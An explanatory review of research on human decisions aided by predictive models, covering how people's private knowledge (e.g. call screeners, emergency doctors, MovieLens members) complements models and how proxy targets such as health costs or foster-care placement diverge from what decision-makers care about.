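# What people know and want that an AI model does not: information asymmetry and target-construct mismatch in studies of AI-assisted decisions

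## What is an AI-assisted decision, and how is it studied in the lab?

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing a computer model's prediction or recommendation about the case. For example, a loan officer might see an applicant's predicted chance of default before approving or refusing the loan, or a doctor might see a risk score before choosing a treatment. The model supplies one piece of evidence, and the person makes the final decision. Some hospitals, banks, courts and child-protection agencies work this way, partly for legal and ethical reasons and partly because they expect a person and a model together to do better than either would alone.

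Outside the laboratory, the person and the model often differ in more than skill. The person may have facts about the case that the model never received, which researchers call information asymmetry. The person may also care about an outcome other than the one the model predicts, which is called target-construct mismatch. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions leave out both. How the models work, how the experiments run and what the experimenters count as success all help explain the effect of that omission.

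### Predictive models

A predictive model is a formula, sometimes a very large one, that turns recorded facts about a case, called features, into an estimate of something unknown. Developers build the model from past cases for which they have both the features and the outcome. The outcomes serve as training labels, and a computer adjusts the numbers in the formula until its output comes as close as possible to those labels. The formula can then predict the outcome of a new case from its features.

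In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built a simple model of apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. The features were eight facts that a property listing might give, and the label was each apartment's sale price between 2013 and 2015. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Each bathroom, for instance, added $350,000 to the predicted price. The model accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. Its prediction was far off for a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, because it added the full $350,000 for the second bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

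### A typical experiment

The usual procedure comes from research on how people take advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. A "judge" makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final answer. In studies of AI-assisted decisions, a model gives the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people use a model's advice, and 20 of them used this sequence.

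One of the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues shows the steps. They recruited about 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Each participant practised on three apartments, entering a price and then learning the true one. They then saw twelve new apartments, each listed with its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, square footage, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances to the nearest subway station and school. Participants priced all twelve before they heard that a model existed or that they could revise their prices, so the model could not influence their first guesses. Then the researchers introduced the model, showed its prediction for each apartment and asked for a final price. Another 200 people saw the same predictions labelled "Human Expert". The researchers scored each price by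 how far it was from the price in the sales record.

Those participants received a flat $1.50. Other experimenters pay for accuracy, to give people a reason to try. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, had 421 people price twelve houses each in Ames, Iowa, once without a model and once with its prediction on the screen. Everyone earned $3, plus a bonus that depended on the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared gaps between guess and sale price:

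bonus = $3.00 − MSE / (3 × 10⁹)

A participant who guessed perfectly would have doubled their pay, and one whose guesses typically missed by about $55,000 lost a dollar of the bonus. Unusually, the researchers disguised two of the six features as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values, so that a model using them could offer something participants could not easily work out for themselves.

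House prices are a popular subject for these experiments because many people have some feel for them, and food works for the same reason. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. In one version of the task, participants chose first, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion and could change their minds. The researchers said they picked nutrition because laypeople know about food, while judges and clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes another experiment, in which people counted jellybeans with an algorithm's help.

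These tasks are fairly representative. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople or online workers, about 309 per experiment on average, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working model. The tasks are convenient because anyone can attempt them, the relevant facts fit on a screen, and the experimenter has an answer key.

### Three scores, and what counts as success

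With an answer key, an experimenter can score people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The score for people alone comes either from participants' first guesses or from a separate group that does the task without the model. The model's score requires only its predictions and the recorded outcomes, not participants.

Complementarity means that the person with the model scores better than the person alone and also better than the model alone. If higher scores are better, the condition is

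score(person with model) > max[score(person alone), score(model alone)].

Many studies test only whether a person with AI does better than the person alone, which is an easier test than doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls the first result "human augmentation" and the second "human-AI synergy."

In their first experiment, with 1,250 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could compare apartment price estimates from the model alone, people alone, and people with the model. On ten ordinary apartments, the model alone had the smallest average error, followed by people with the model and then people without it. The model helped participants, but on average they would have done better by copying its prediction. On a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, the order was reversed. People who had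 never seen the model came closest to the true price, followed by people with the model and then the model alone.

That is also the average result across the field. The 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly non-generative AI, found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the analysis for generative AI only and reports a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons could be used to estimate the shortfall, because most of the experiments never measured the AI by itself. Results also vary so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular use.

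People sometimes use models badly, but even someone who uses a good model well can improve on it only by contributing something it lacks. Guo and colleagues point out that published results often leave it unclear how the person's information differed from the model's.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers measure reliance answer by answer. Under the usual definitions, which Raees and Papangelis set out, a person over-relies by accepting wrong advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. Suppose the question is whether a house sold for more than $200,000. If the model wrongly predicts that it did, a participant who agrees is over-relying. If the model correctly predicts that it did, a participant who answers "no" is under-relying.

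These definitions take no notice of the first guess, and so they run together rather different behaviour. Someone who already thought "yes" and then saw the model's "yes" has made a mistake, but it is not obvious that they relied on anything. About half of the experiments in the review therefore use a finer pair of measures, which count only the cases where the first guess and the advice disagree:

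- *Relative AI reliance* concerns cases in which the first guess was wrong and the advice right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* concerns cases in which the first guess was right and the advice wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person stood firm.

A participant who scores high on both can tell good advice from bad, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Measuring it is one reason participants make a first guess in so many experiments.

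Price estimates need a different measure, since hardly anybody guesses a sale price exactly. A common one is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the model's prediction divided by the distance between their first estimate and that prediction. A participant who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This doesn't measure whether the participant was right to move. To judge that, an experimenter needs a standard of correctness, which is nearly always the recorded outcome.

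### The same decision at a child-abuse hotline

A screener at a child-abuse hotline takes a call about a family and has to decide whether the agency should investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the screener also sees a risk score from a model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) explain in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* that a model of this kind uses administrative data about the child and the family, while only the screener knows what the caller says. The model and the screener also differ in their target. The Allegheny model predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years. According to *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022), screeners concentrate on whether the child is in danger in the near term.

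Five letters are enough to describe the situation. They follow the notation that Guerdan and colleagues set out in full in 2023. The table applies them to the hotline and the apartment experiment.

| Letter | Meaning | At the hotline | In the apartment experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Features: the recorded facts that the model uses | Administrative records on the child and family | The eight facts on the screen |
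| Z | Unobservables: facts that bear on the outcome and are missing from the model's inputs | What the caller says, and how | The view, the light, the state of the kitchen; no participant learns these either |
| D | The decision | Investigate or not | The final price that the participant enters |
| Y | Proxy: the recorded outcome that the model predicts | Foster-care placement within two years | The sale price |
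| Y* | Construct: what the decision-maker cares about | Serious harm to the child | The sale price again |

The star in Y* marks something that the decision-maker cares about but often cannot look up. For example, records don't show whether a child was safe. They do show foster-care placement, which serves as a proxy for harm, but an imperfect one because a child can suffer abuse that never leads to a placement. The two settings also differ in whether the decision D can affect the outcome. An investigation may lead to help for the family and so change what happens to the child, but guessing the price of an apartment that has already sold cannot change that price.

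Every case has a Z, including every apartment, because no list of features is complete. It matters whether the person knows any of it. The screener does, but the participant in the apartment experiment has only a general sense of what homes cost and no facts about the particular apartment beyond the listed features.

The apartment experiment therefore rests on two assumptions, which Guerdan and colleagues also found in most of the laboratory studies they reviewed. The first is that the person and the model have the same information about the case, so X contains everything the person knows about it. The second is that the model's target, the recorded outcome Y, is the same as what the decision-maker wants, Y*, so the best prediction of Y is also the best decision.

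## What can a person know that the model does not?

At a hotline or in a hospital, the person making the decision usually knows something about the case that is missing from the model's features. Why a fact is missing matters, because a developer can add some missing facts as a column in a table but can do nothing about others.

### Why facts go missing

Some facts are never recorded. A call screener hears whether the caller sounds frightened or spiteful, and a doctor sees that a patient is pale and confused. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) adds the example of sports scouts, whom teams pay to judge players in ways that are hard to put into a table.

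Other facts are written down somewhere but still don't reach the model. Emergency rooms use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to judge how dangerous bleeding in the stomach or bowel is. The score uses nine facts about the patient, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin level. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, although those drugs make severe bleeding more likely. A doctor can ask the patient about them, but the hospital's records may not list them, especially if the patient has seldom seen a doctor.

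A model can also receive a fact without most of its detail. Since 2018, the Allegheny tool has received some information about the current allegation, but only as a category that the screener picks from a fixed list, such as "Parent/Child Conflict" (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, 2022). The category is the same whether the conflict was a shouting match over homework or something much worse.

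A person may also know facts that are too recent or too rare for the model's data to cover. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should disregard it. The injury happened after the last entry in the data, and a column for broken legs would hardly have helped, because the past cases would have included too few of them to estimate their effect. A person doesn't need past cases because they understand that a broken leg makes it hard to go out.

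Meehl did not mean the example to justify overriding formulas freely. A chapter of the same book reviews the studies that had compared clinicians with formulas, and in nearly all of them simple formulas predicted at least as well as clinicians did. The broken leg is persuasive because nobody disputes it and its effect is nearly certain, but neither is usually true of a clinician's impression of a patient.

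The model also has information that the person lacks. The Allegheny tool automatically pulls hundreds of features from several administrative databases. Screeners can look up many of the same records, but Kawakami and colleagues report that screeners struggle to use them systematically because so many calls come in. The tool's score summarizes how often families with similar histories later had a child placed in foster care, which even a screener with time to read everything could not work out from memory.

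### What the call screeners knew

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the Allegheny hotline, observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They sat with screeners through 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation that used the tool, and asked the workers to think aloud as they decided. The tool gives each case a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or above, the county expects an investigation, and a supervisor who disagrees must follow an override procedure.

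Much of what the workers knew was of the broken-leg type. In one case the score seemed high mainly because it included the father's records, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool could not account for the visitor, and the workers sent the case for investigation.

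Screeners also knew things about the people who called. A family's score tends to rise with the number of past reports, but some reports come from separated parents who repeatedly report each other during a custody dispute. Screeners called these "retaliation reports" and gave them less weight. They also discounted some old facts. For example, one screener set aside a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for a decade and seemed to have started a new life.

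The same workers knew very little about the tool, even though it had been in use for about five years. The county deliberately told them little because it feared they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. So they experimented. Screeners made a game of guessing the score before it appeared, and some ran the tool twice, with and without a particular family member, to see what changed. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added two new allegations to a case and saw the score go up. Several believed that more people on a report always meant a higher score, but only additional parents and alleged perpetrators raise it, while additional children lower it. One worker compared using the score to "religious faith", and another wondered whether dead relatives counted. Workers also wondered whether the tool drew on county databases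 that they could not easily open themselves.

Private knowledge is harder to use when a person doesn't know what information the model has. A screener who hears from a caller that a child's mother is taking drugs has learned something important about the child's risk. But if the model's score already includes the mother's treatment records, raising the estimate again counts the same fact twice. To adjust the score by the right amount, the screener also needs to know what the model has left out.

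The study covers 13 people in one office. Kawakami and colleagues did not check the workers' judgements against what later happened to the children, so some of the "retaliation reports" may have been true. To find out whether people really know things the model does not, researchers need a record of past decisions and their outcomes.

### A test for private knowledge

An obvious check is to see who predicts better. But a person can know something valuable and still predict worse than the model. Alur and colleagues show how with a small example. Let the outcome be

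Y = X + Z + noise,

where X is a feature and Z is a fact that only the expert can observe. A model trained on X will estimate its effect precisely. The expert is cruder, and registers only whether each quantity is above or below zero:

expert's forecast = sign(X) + sign(Z) + noise.

For some distributions of X and Z, the model is much more accurate than the expert, but the expert's forecast still contains information about Z that no model trained only on X could provide.

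Alur and colleagues therefore propose a four-step test of whether the expert adds any information beyond X, regardless of who is more accurate. The null hypothesis is that, among cases with the same X, the expert's forecast is statistically independent of the outcome.

1. From past cases, pick pairs whose features are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two human forecasts and leave the outcomes where they are.
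3. Compute the total error of the forecasts in this shuffled dataset. Repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Find the share of shuffled datasets in which the forecasts did as well as the real ones or better, breaking ties at random. That share is, in effect, the p-value.

If two patients have the same model inputs and the doctor can't tell them apart, swapping the doctor's forecasts for them makes no difference to the error on average. If such swaps tend to increase the error, the doctor must have been responding to something relevant to the outcome that is not in the model's inputs.

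Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. Measured this way, the doctors were right 55% of the time. They admitted 86% of patients, many of whom could have gone home. Admitting only patients with a Glasgow-Blatchford score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have included 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99% for the doctors.

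The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the score, then swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. In most pairs the swap did not change the number of errors, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. The number changed in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those it rose (p < 0.001). The doctors were telling apart patients whom no model trained on those nine inputs could distinguish, even though a simple rule based on the same inputs would arguably have produced better decisions.

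A negative result would have been weaker evidence, because the test can miss private knowledge when there are few pairs. With only 100 pairs, it gave a p-value of 0.061 for the same doctors, which most researchers would not count as a detection. The knowledge is private only in the sense that the nine inputs don't capture it, so a model that also received the patient's list of drugs might recover some of it. The method also needs near-identical cases, which are hard to find when a model has hundreds of features. A researcher can instead pair cases for which one particular model made the same prediction, but that tests only whether people add something to that model.

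The test also takes the outcome as given, which is a problem because admitting a patient may change it. Alur and colleagues do not address this problem in general, but they point out that in these hospitals a separate specialist decided on urgent treatment, and that the data show which discharged patients came back.

### How much the knowledge is worth

A small p-value shows that the doctors knew something, but not how much difference it could make. The 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues, which also contains the house-price experiment with disguised features, supplies a measure. It imagines a perfect user, who knows how often each combination of prediction, human judgement and outcome occurs and always chooses the decision with the best expected payoff. Write R(M) for that user's expected payoff with only the model's prediction M, and R(M, H) for the payoff with the human's judgement H as well.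 The value of the human's signal is then

R(M, H) − R(M).

Exchanging M and H gives the value of the model's prediction to someone who already has the human's judgement.

Guo and colleagues explain their framework with the decision to carry an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100, carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50, and otherwise there is no loss. Taking the umbrella therefore has the lower expected loss when the chance of rain is above one in three. Suppose the forecast puts the chance at 30%. The perfect user leaves the umbrella at home, for an expected loss of 30. Now suppose the user can also look at the sky. Half the time it is dark, which raises the chance of rain to 50%, and half the time it is clear, which lowers it to 10%. The user takes the umbrella under a dark sky, for an expected loss of 25, and leaves it under a clear one, for an expected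 loss of 10. The average is 17.5, so looking at the sky reduces the expected loss by 12.5.

If a look at the sky only ever moved the chance of rain to 32% or 28%, it would still improve the forecast, but the person would leave the umbrella at home either way, so the look would be worth nothing. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, found this pattern in medical data. They combined an image classifier's predictions with five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 pairs of reader and condition. On average the readings clearly improved the predictions. When a missed disease and a false alarm were treated as equally bad, readings that improved the prediction more also tended to be worth more to the decision. The researchers then kept the readings and predictions fixed but treated a false alarm as five times as bad as a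 miss, so that acting was worthwhile only when the chance of disease was above five in six. By their estimate, the readings were now worth nothing in 18 of the 25 pairs. The value of what a person knows therefore depends partly on how bad each kind of error is.

Guo and colleagues applied their measure to two existing datasets. In the first, they compared radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with the predictions of five image models, using blood tests related to heart trouble as the outcome. For all five models, the reports and the predictions each added value to the other. The second dataset held judgements by 5,524 people on whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the value that a perfect user could have extracted from everything available, compared with about 15% for people's own judgements. Judgements made with the AI's help carried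 only about 30%, so people left much of the AI's information unused.

The measure captures only what shows up in a recorded judgement. A doctor may notice that one patient looks much worse than another, but if the doctor admits both to hospital, the recorded decisions don't reflect that difference. The measure can therefore underestimate what a person knows when a decision has only two options.

### Can a language model read the notes instead?

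People put a good deal of their private knowledge in writing, as when screeners write up their calls or radiologists dictate reports. Older predictive models could make little use of such text, but a language model can process it, so a developer might hope to add what the person knows to the model's inputs.

*COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to search a text for findings that an existing recommendation has not already taken into account. First, a language model lists the findings in a collection of texts, such as an enlarged heart on an X-ray report, and marks which texts contain each one. A statistical model then estimates how the outcome depends on those findings and the recommendation together. Finally, the researchers train the language model to choose findings, rewarding it according to how much they would help a perfect user who already has the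 recommendation. It receives no reward for findings that are not in the text or for true findings that the recommendation already reflects.

To test this, the researchers built a recommendation that deliberately left out two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. Their system matched the missing findings to the right patients better than a model that was prompted to look for them but not trained (0.67 against 0.42, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then had 232 online participants judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, counting the majority view of a large group of raters as correct. Participants who had a recommendation from one subgroup of raters were right 49.8% of the time, and 60.9% with the system's findings added. Showing them the prediction of a strong model trained on the same material did not help (48.2%).

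Those participants had the whole conversation in front of them, so the findings drew their attention to facts they already had. That is useful, and it suggests that language models can help when a fact is written down but nobody has used it. However, the system discards findings that are too rare for a reliable estimate, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may matter to experts. A broken leg is a finding of this kind. A cardiologist who reviewed several patients' cases with the researchers noticed a history of heart problems that the system had missed. A model also cannot recover a caller's tone of voice from the written record if the screener did not note it.

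One might still expect a large enough quantity of data to make up for unwritten facts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested this on MovieLens, a website where members rate films and receive recommendations. The site showed members the titles of films and asked how they would rate the ones they had not seen. The researchers found 551 such guesses, from 277 members, that the member followed with a real rating at least a day later. They think of a rating as a sum:

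rating = the film's general appeal + the member's generosity + the match between the two + the luck of the evening.

A recommender trained on some 33 million ratings can estimate the first two terms well, but it can estimate the match only as far as the member's past ratings reveal it. The member may know that the trailer didn't interest them, or that a friend with similar taste loved the film, though nobody can predict how chance events that evening will affect the rating.

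The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for the recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding the guess to all the information available to the recommenders reduced the mean squared error by 26%. A member's earlier guesses about other films could not replace the current one, which suggests that the private knowledge concerned the particular film rather than a general taste that a recommender could learn once and reuse.

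The members' advantage disappeared for older films with many ratings, where the machines did as well or better. In ranking one member's films, the trained recommenders ordered 64% to 67% of pairs correctly, compared with 72% for the member, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison favours the person in some respects. People ought to be good at predicting what they will enjoy, whereas a screener has no comparable access to life inside a stranger's home. The recommenders also learned mainly from ratings, and none was a language model that could read reviews. Members also rate mostly films they expected to like, although the result held when Chen and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for that.

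### Noise and prejudice

People who override a formula nearly always claim to know something it leaves out, but sometimes they are only adding noise. Alur and colleagues cite research finding that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A judge in that position might sincerely explain the longer sentence by something about the defendant.

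The swap test handles a decision-maker's bad mood well. The mood falls on one of two similar defendants at random, so swapping their forecasts would reduce the errors about as often as it increased them. Prejudice is harder to exclude. If a screener's unfounded distrust of certain families is unrelated to the outcome, the test will treat it as noise. But some recorded outcomes, such as foster-care placement, depend on officials' decisions. If those officials share the screener's prejudice, the prejudiced forecasts will come true more often than expected by chance, and the test will detect the prejudice as a real signal about placements.

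Evidence that a person has a real signal does not show that they use it well. The emergency doctors passed the test and still admitted far more patients than needed to stay. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones.

Private knowledge would be more useful if people could tell when it was sound. The MovieLens members also stated how sure they were of each guess, but Chen and colleagues found that their stated confidence added almost nothing to the forecast once the guess itself was included. Members were surest about films they expected to love or hate. For a given guess, the most confident members were more over-optimistic than the least confident, and their later ratings fell short of the guess by 0.4 stars more.

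## How can the model's target differ from what the decision-maker wants?

MovieLens members were predicting their own later ratings, which the website recorded, so their guesses could be checked. There is no such record of the harm that a call screener worries about, so the Allegheny model predicts foster-care placement instead.

The term for this gap, target-construct mismatch, comes from *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023). Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked out eight widely used or especially consequential systems, and listed the construct and the proxy for each. Four of these systems appear below, including COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, and Upstart, an online lender.

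| System | Construct | Proxy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster-care placement or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health-care costs | Whether to put a patient in a programme for high-risk patients |
| COMPAS | Pretrial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant before trial, or what bail to set |
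| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to offer a loan, and at what rate |

A model's target may be a proxy for something that can't be fully measured. Nobody can record every crime, so COMPAS relies on arrests, which also depend on where the police look. Sometimes nobody has defined the aim precisely. "Job performance" might mean sales at one firm and staying for a year at another. A target can also suit an institution better than the public, as when a police force wants to issue more speeding tickets but the public wants safer roads. Social scientists often use imperfect proxies too, but mostly to study groups. A risk score affects what happens to a particular person, so an error in the proxy can do more damage.

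### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Companies rarely let outsiders see a model's scores, training data and target together, which makes a mismatch hard to measure. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) after obtaining the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Their study does not name the algorithm, but Wang and colleagues identify it as ImpactPro.

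The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and additional appointments. Each year the algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race. The hospital automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider the programme for anyone above the 55th.

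Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, although the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured medical need. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, kidney failure, anaemia and hypertension among Black patients at a given score.

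However, the score predicted costs similarly for the two groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The two findings are compatible because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty in getting to appointments, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will reproduce that difference.

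The researchers simulated a programme without the gap to see how many people this affected. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients marked for automatic enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models of their own on the same patients and features, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

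| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, even though all three models look respectable by the usual measures and a developer could have defended any of the labels.

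Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and knew their patients, but they corrected only slightly for the mismatch. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

There were sensible reasons to use cost as the label. The programme existed partly to save money, sicker patients generally cost more, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to compare ten leading algorithms. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it reproduced the result on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. Changing the label to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

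The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients who struggle to see a doctor may be sicker than they appear. Need was itself a stand-in for the hospital's goal, which was to enrol the patients who would benefit most. The hospital assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, but a measure of illness alone cannot show how much enrolment would help a patient.

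### Five ways for a target to go wrong

Guerdan and colleagues use a causal diagram to sort out such problems. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the second. With the letters introduced earlier, the main arrows are:

- X → D and Z → D. Both the recorded features and the facts missing from the model's inputs influence the decision. The model's part in the decision depends on X alone.
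- Y* → Y. What the decision-maker cares about affects what the records show.
- D → Y* and D → Y. In some tasks, the decision changes the outcome and the record of it.

X and Z are also linked to the outcome, but the direction of causation varies. For example, smoking can cause a disease, while an abnormal test result is usually caused by one. Guerdan and colleagues use this diagram to derive five sources of bias in a model's target.

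Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the proxy Y and the construct Y*, such as the difference between health costs and health needs. The harm depends on the pattern of the errors. A model with enough data can average out random errors. If the records miss real cases more often than they include false ones, the estimated risks will be biased. Errors that depend on who the person is are even more harmful, because they can make the model rank people's risks in the wrong order.

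Intervention effects arise because past decisions changed the outcomes in the training data. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Hospitals tended to send patients with asthma to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk, and the model was trained on those outcomes.

The same thing can happen at a hotline. Suppose that, out of every 100 families of a certain kind, 60 would see a child come to harm if the agency did nothing, and that an investigation halves this risk. If the agency has investigated 80 of them, chosen at random, harm will follow in about 36 cases: 24 among the 80 and 12 among the other 20. A model trained on these cases will put the risk at 36%. It will rank such families below others whose risk is 40% and whom the agency has never investigated. The screener needs

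P(harm if nobody investigates | X),

but the records supply

P(harm after whatever the agency did | X).

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) warn that a model of this kind will screen out the families most likely to benefit from help. A lender has the opposite requirement, because it needs to know the risk of default if it grants the loan.

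With selective labels, the records contain the outcome only for cases that received a particular decision. For example, an agency cannot place a child in foster care without first investigating. If a screener dismisses a call, the records will show no placement, however dangerous the home, unless a later call leads to an investigation. Lenders have the same problem, because an applicant who never received a loan cannot default on it.

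Selection bias makes the problem of selective labels worse. Judges choose whom to release, partly based on the same features that the model uses, so released defendants can differ systematically from detained ones. Releasing defendants by lottery would avoid this difference, though the court would still have no record of what the detained defendants would have done. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that models of re-arrest perform worse for groups that courts have historically denied bail, since the data contain fewer outcomes for them.

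Statisticians can correct for some of this by comparing people who have the same features but received different decisions. The comparison is confounded unless the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. In the Allegheny example, the visiting relative prompted the investigation but is missing from the model's features. If a child in that family later comes to harm while a child in a similar family without a visitor does not, the investigation will appear to have done no good, or even to have caused the harm. Coston and colleagues note that when such factors are missing from all of the data, researchers can often only estimate a range that contains the true risk.

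### When the decision cannot change the outcome

Of these five problems, only measurement error can arise when the decision does not affect the outcome. In the apartment experiment, for example, guesses cannot change the sale prices, so there is no intervention effect. The sale price is on record whatever anyone guesses, so the labels are not selective, and earlier guesses did not determine which prices the researchers could find. Hidden factors cannot confound an estimate of the decision's effect, because there is no effect to estimate.

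Measurement error is still possible. A sale price is not the same as what a home is worth to a particular buyer, and a majority vote among paid raters may not settle whether a comment is toxic. The data can also be unrepresentative for reasons other than earlier decisions by the model's users. For example, apartments that never sold have no sale price.

Unobservables also affect the two kinds of task differently. Someone who had visited one of the apartments could have used what they saw to correct the model's prediction, and their knowledge would not have distorted the model's training data. Guerdan and colleagues therefore see unobservables in such tasks as a chance for the person and the model to complement each other.

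Hospital data already reflect what doctors know, because doctors act on that knowledge when they treat patients. Suppose doctors have always admitted patients who look pale and confused, and prompt treatment has usually saved them. If the records contain only ordinary test results followed by a good recovery, a model will learn that patients with those results are safe to send home. A doctor who can see the patient can correct this error, which arose because earlier doctors treated such patients well. If the doctor follows the model's score instead, the patient will go without the treatment that led to those recoveries.

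Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a predictive model is itself an intervention. It changes how people decide, which changes the outcomes, and accuracy on old data does not show whether the change is for the better.

### Goals that no prediction covers

Suppose two defendants each have a 20% chance of committing a crime if released before trial. One lives alone, and the other is the only carer for two small children. A judge might reasonably detain the first and release the second, because detaining the second would do more harm. A prediction of crime does not account for that harm, so the judge could make this choice even while agreeing with the model about the risk and accepting arrests as a measure of crime.

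Researchers call such further goals omitted payoffs. A simple version of the judge's problem is to choose the decision with the lower total cost:

- cost of release = (chance of a crime) × (harm done by the crime)
- cost of detention = harm done to the defendant and the family

The model estimates only the chance of a crime. If it was trained on arrests, that estimate may be wrong, and a better record of crimes would improve it. But even a complete record would not measure the drawbacks of detention. One way to tell measurement error from an omitted payoff is to ask whether a perfect measure of the same outcome would solve the problem.

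The distinction is not always clear. Coston and colleagues apply the term "omitted payoffs" to cases where screeners want to reduce both immediate danger to a child and the long-term risk of neglect. A second model might predict neglect, so that goal is omitted only because the developer chose a single target. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh neglect against immediate danger. Fairness and liberty are harder to add, because people disagree about what they require as well as about what will happen. Other researchers use the term even more loosely, for almost any difference between a person's aims and a model's target, including errors in the proxy.

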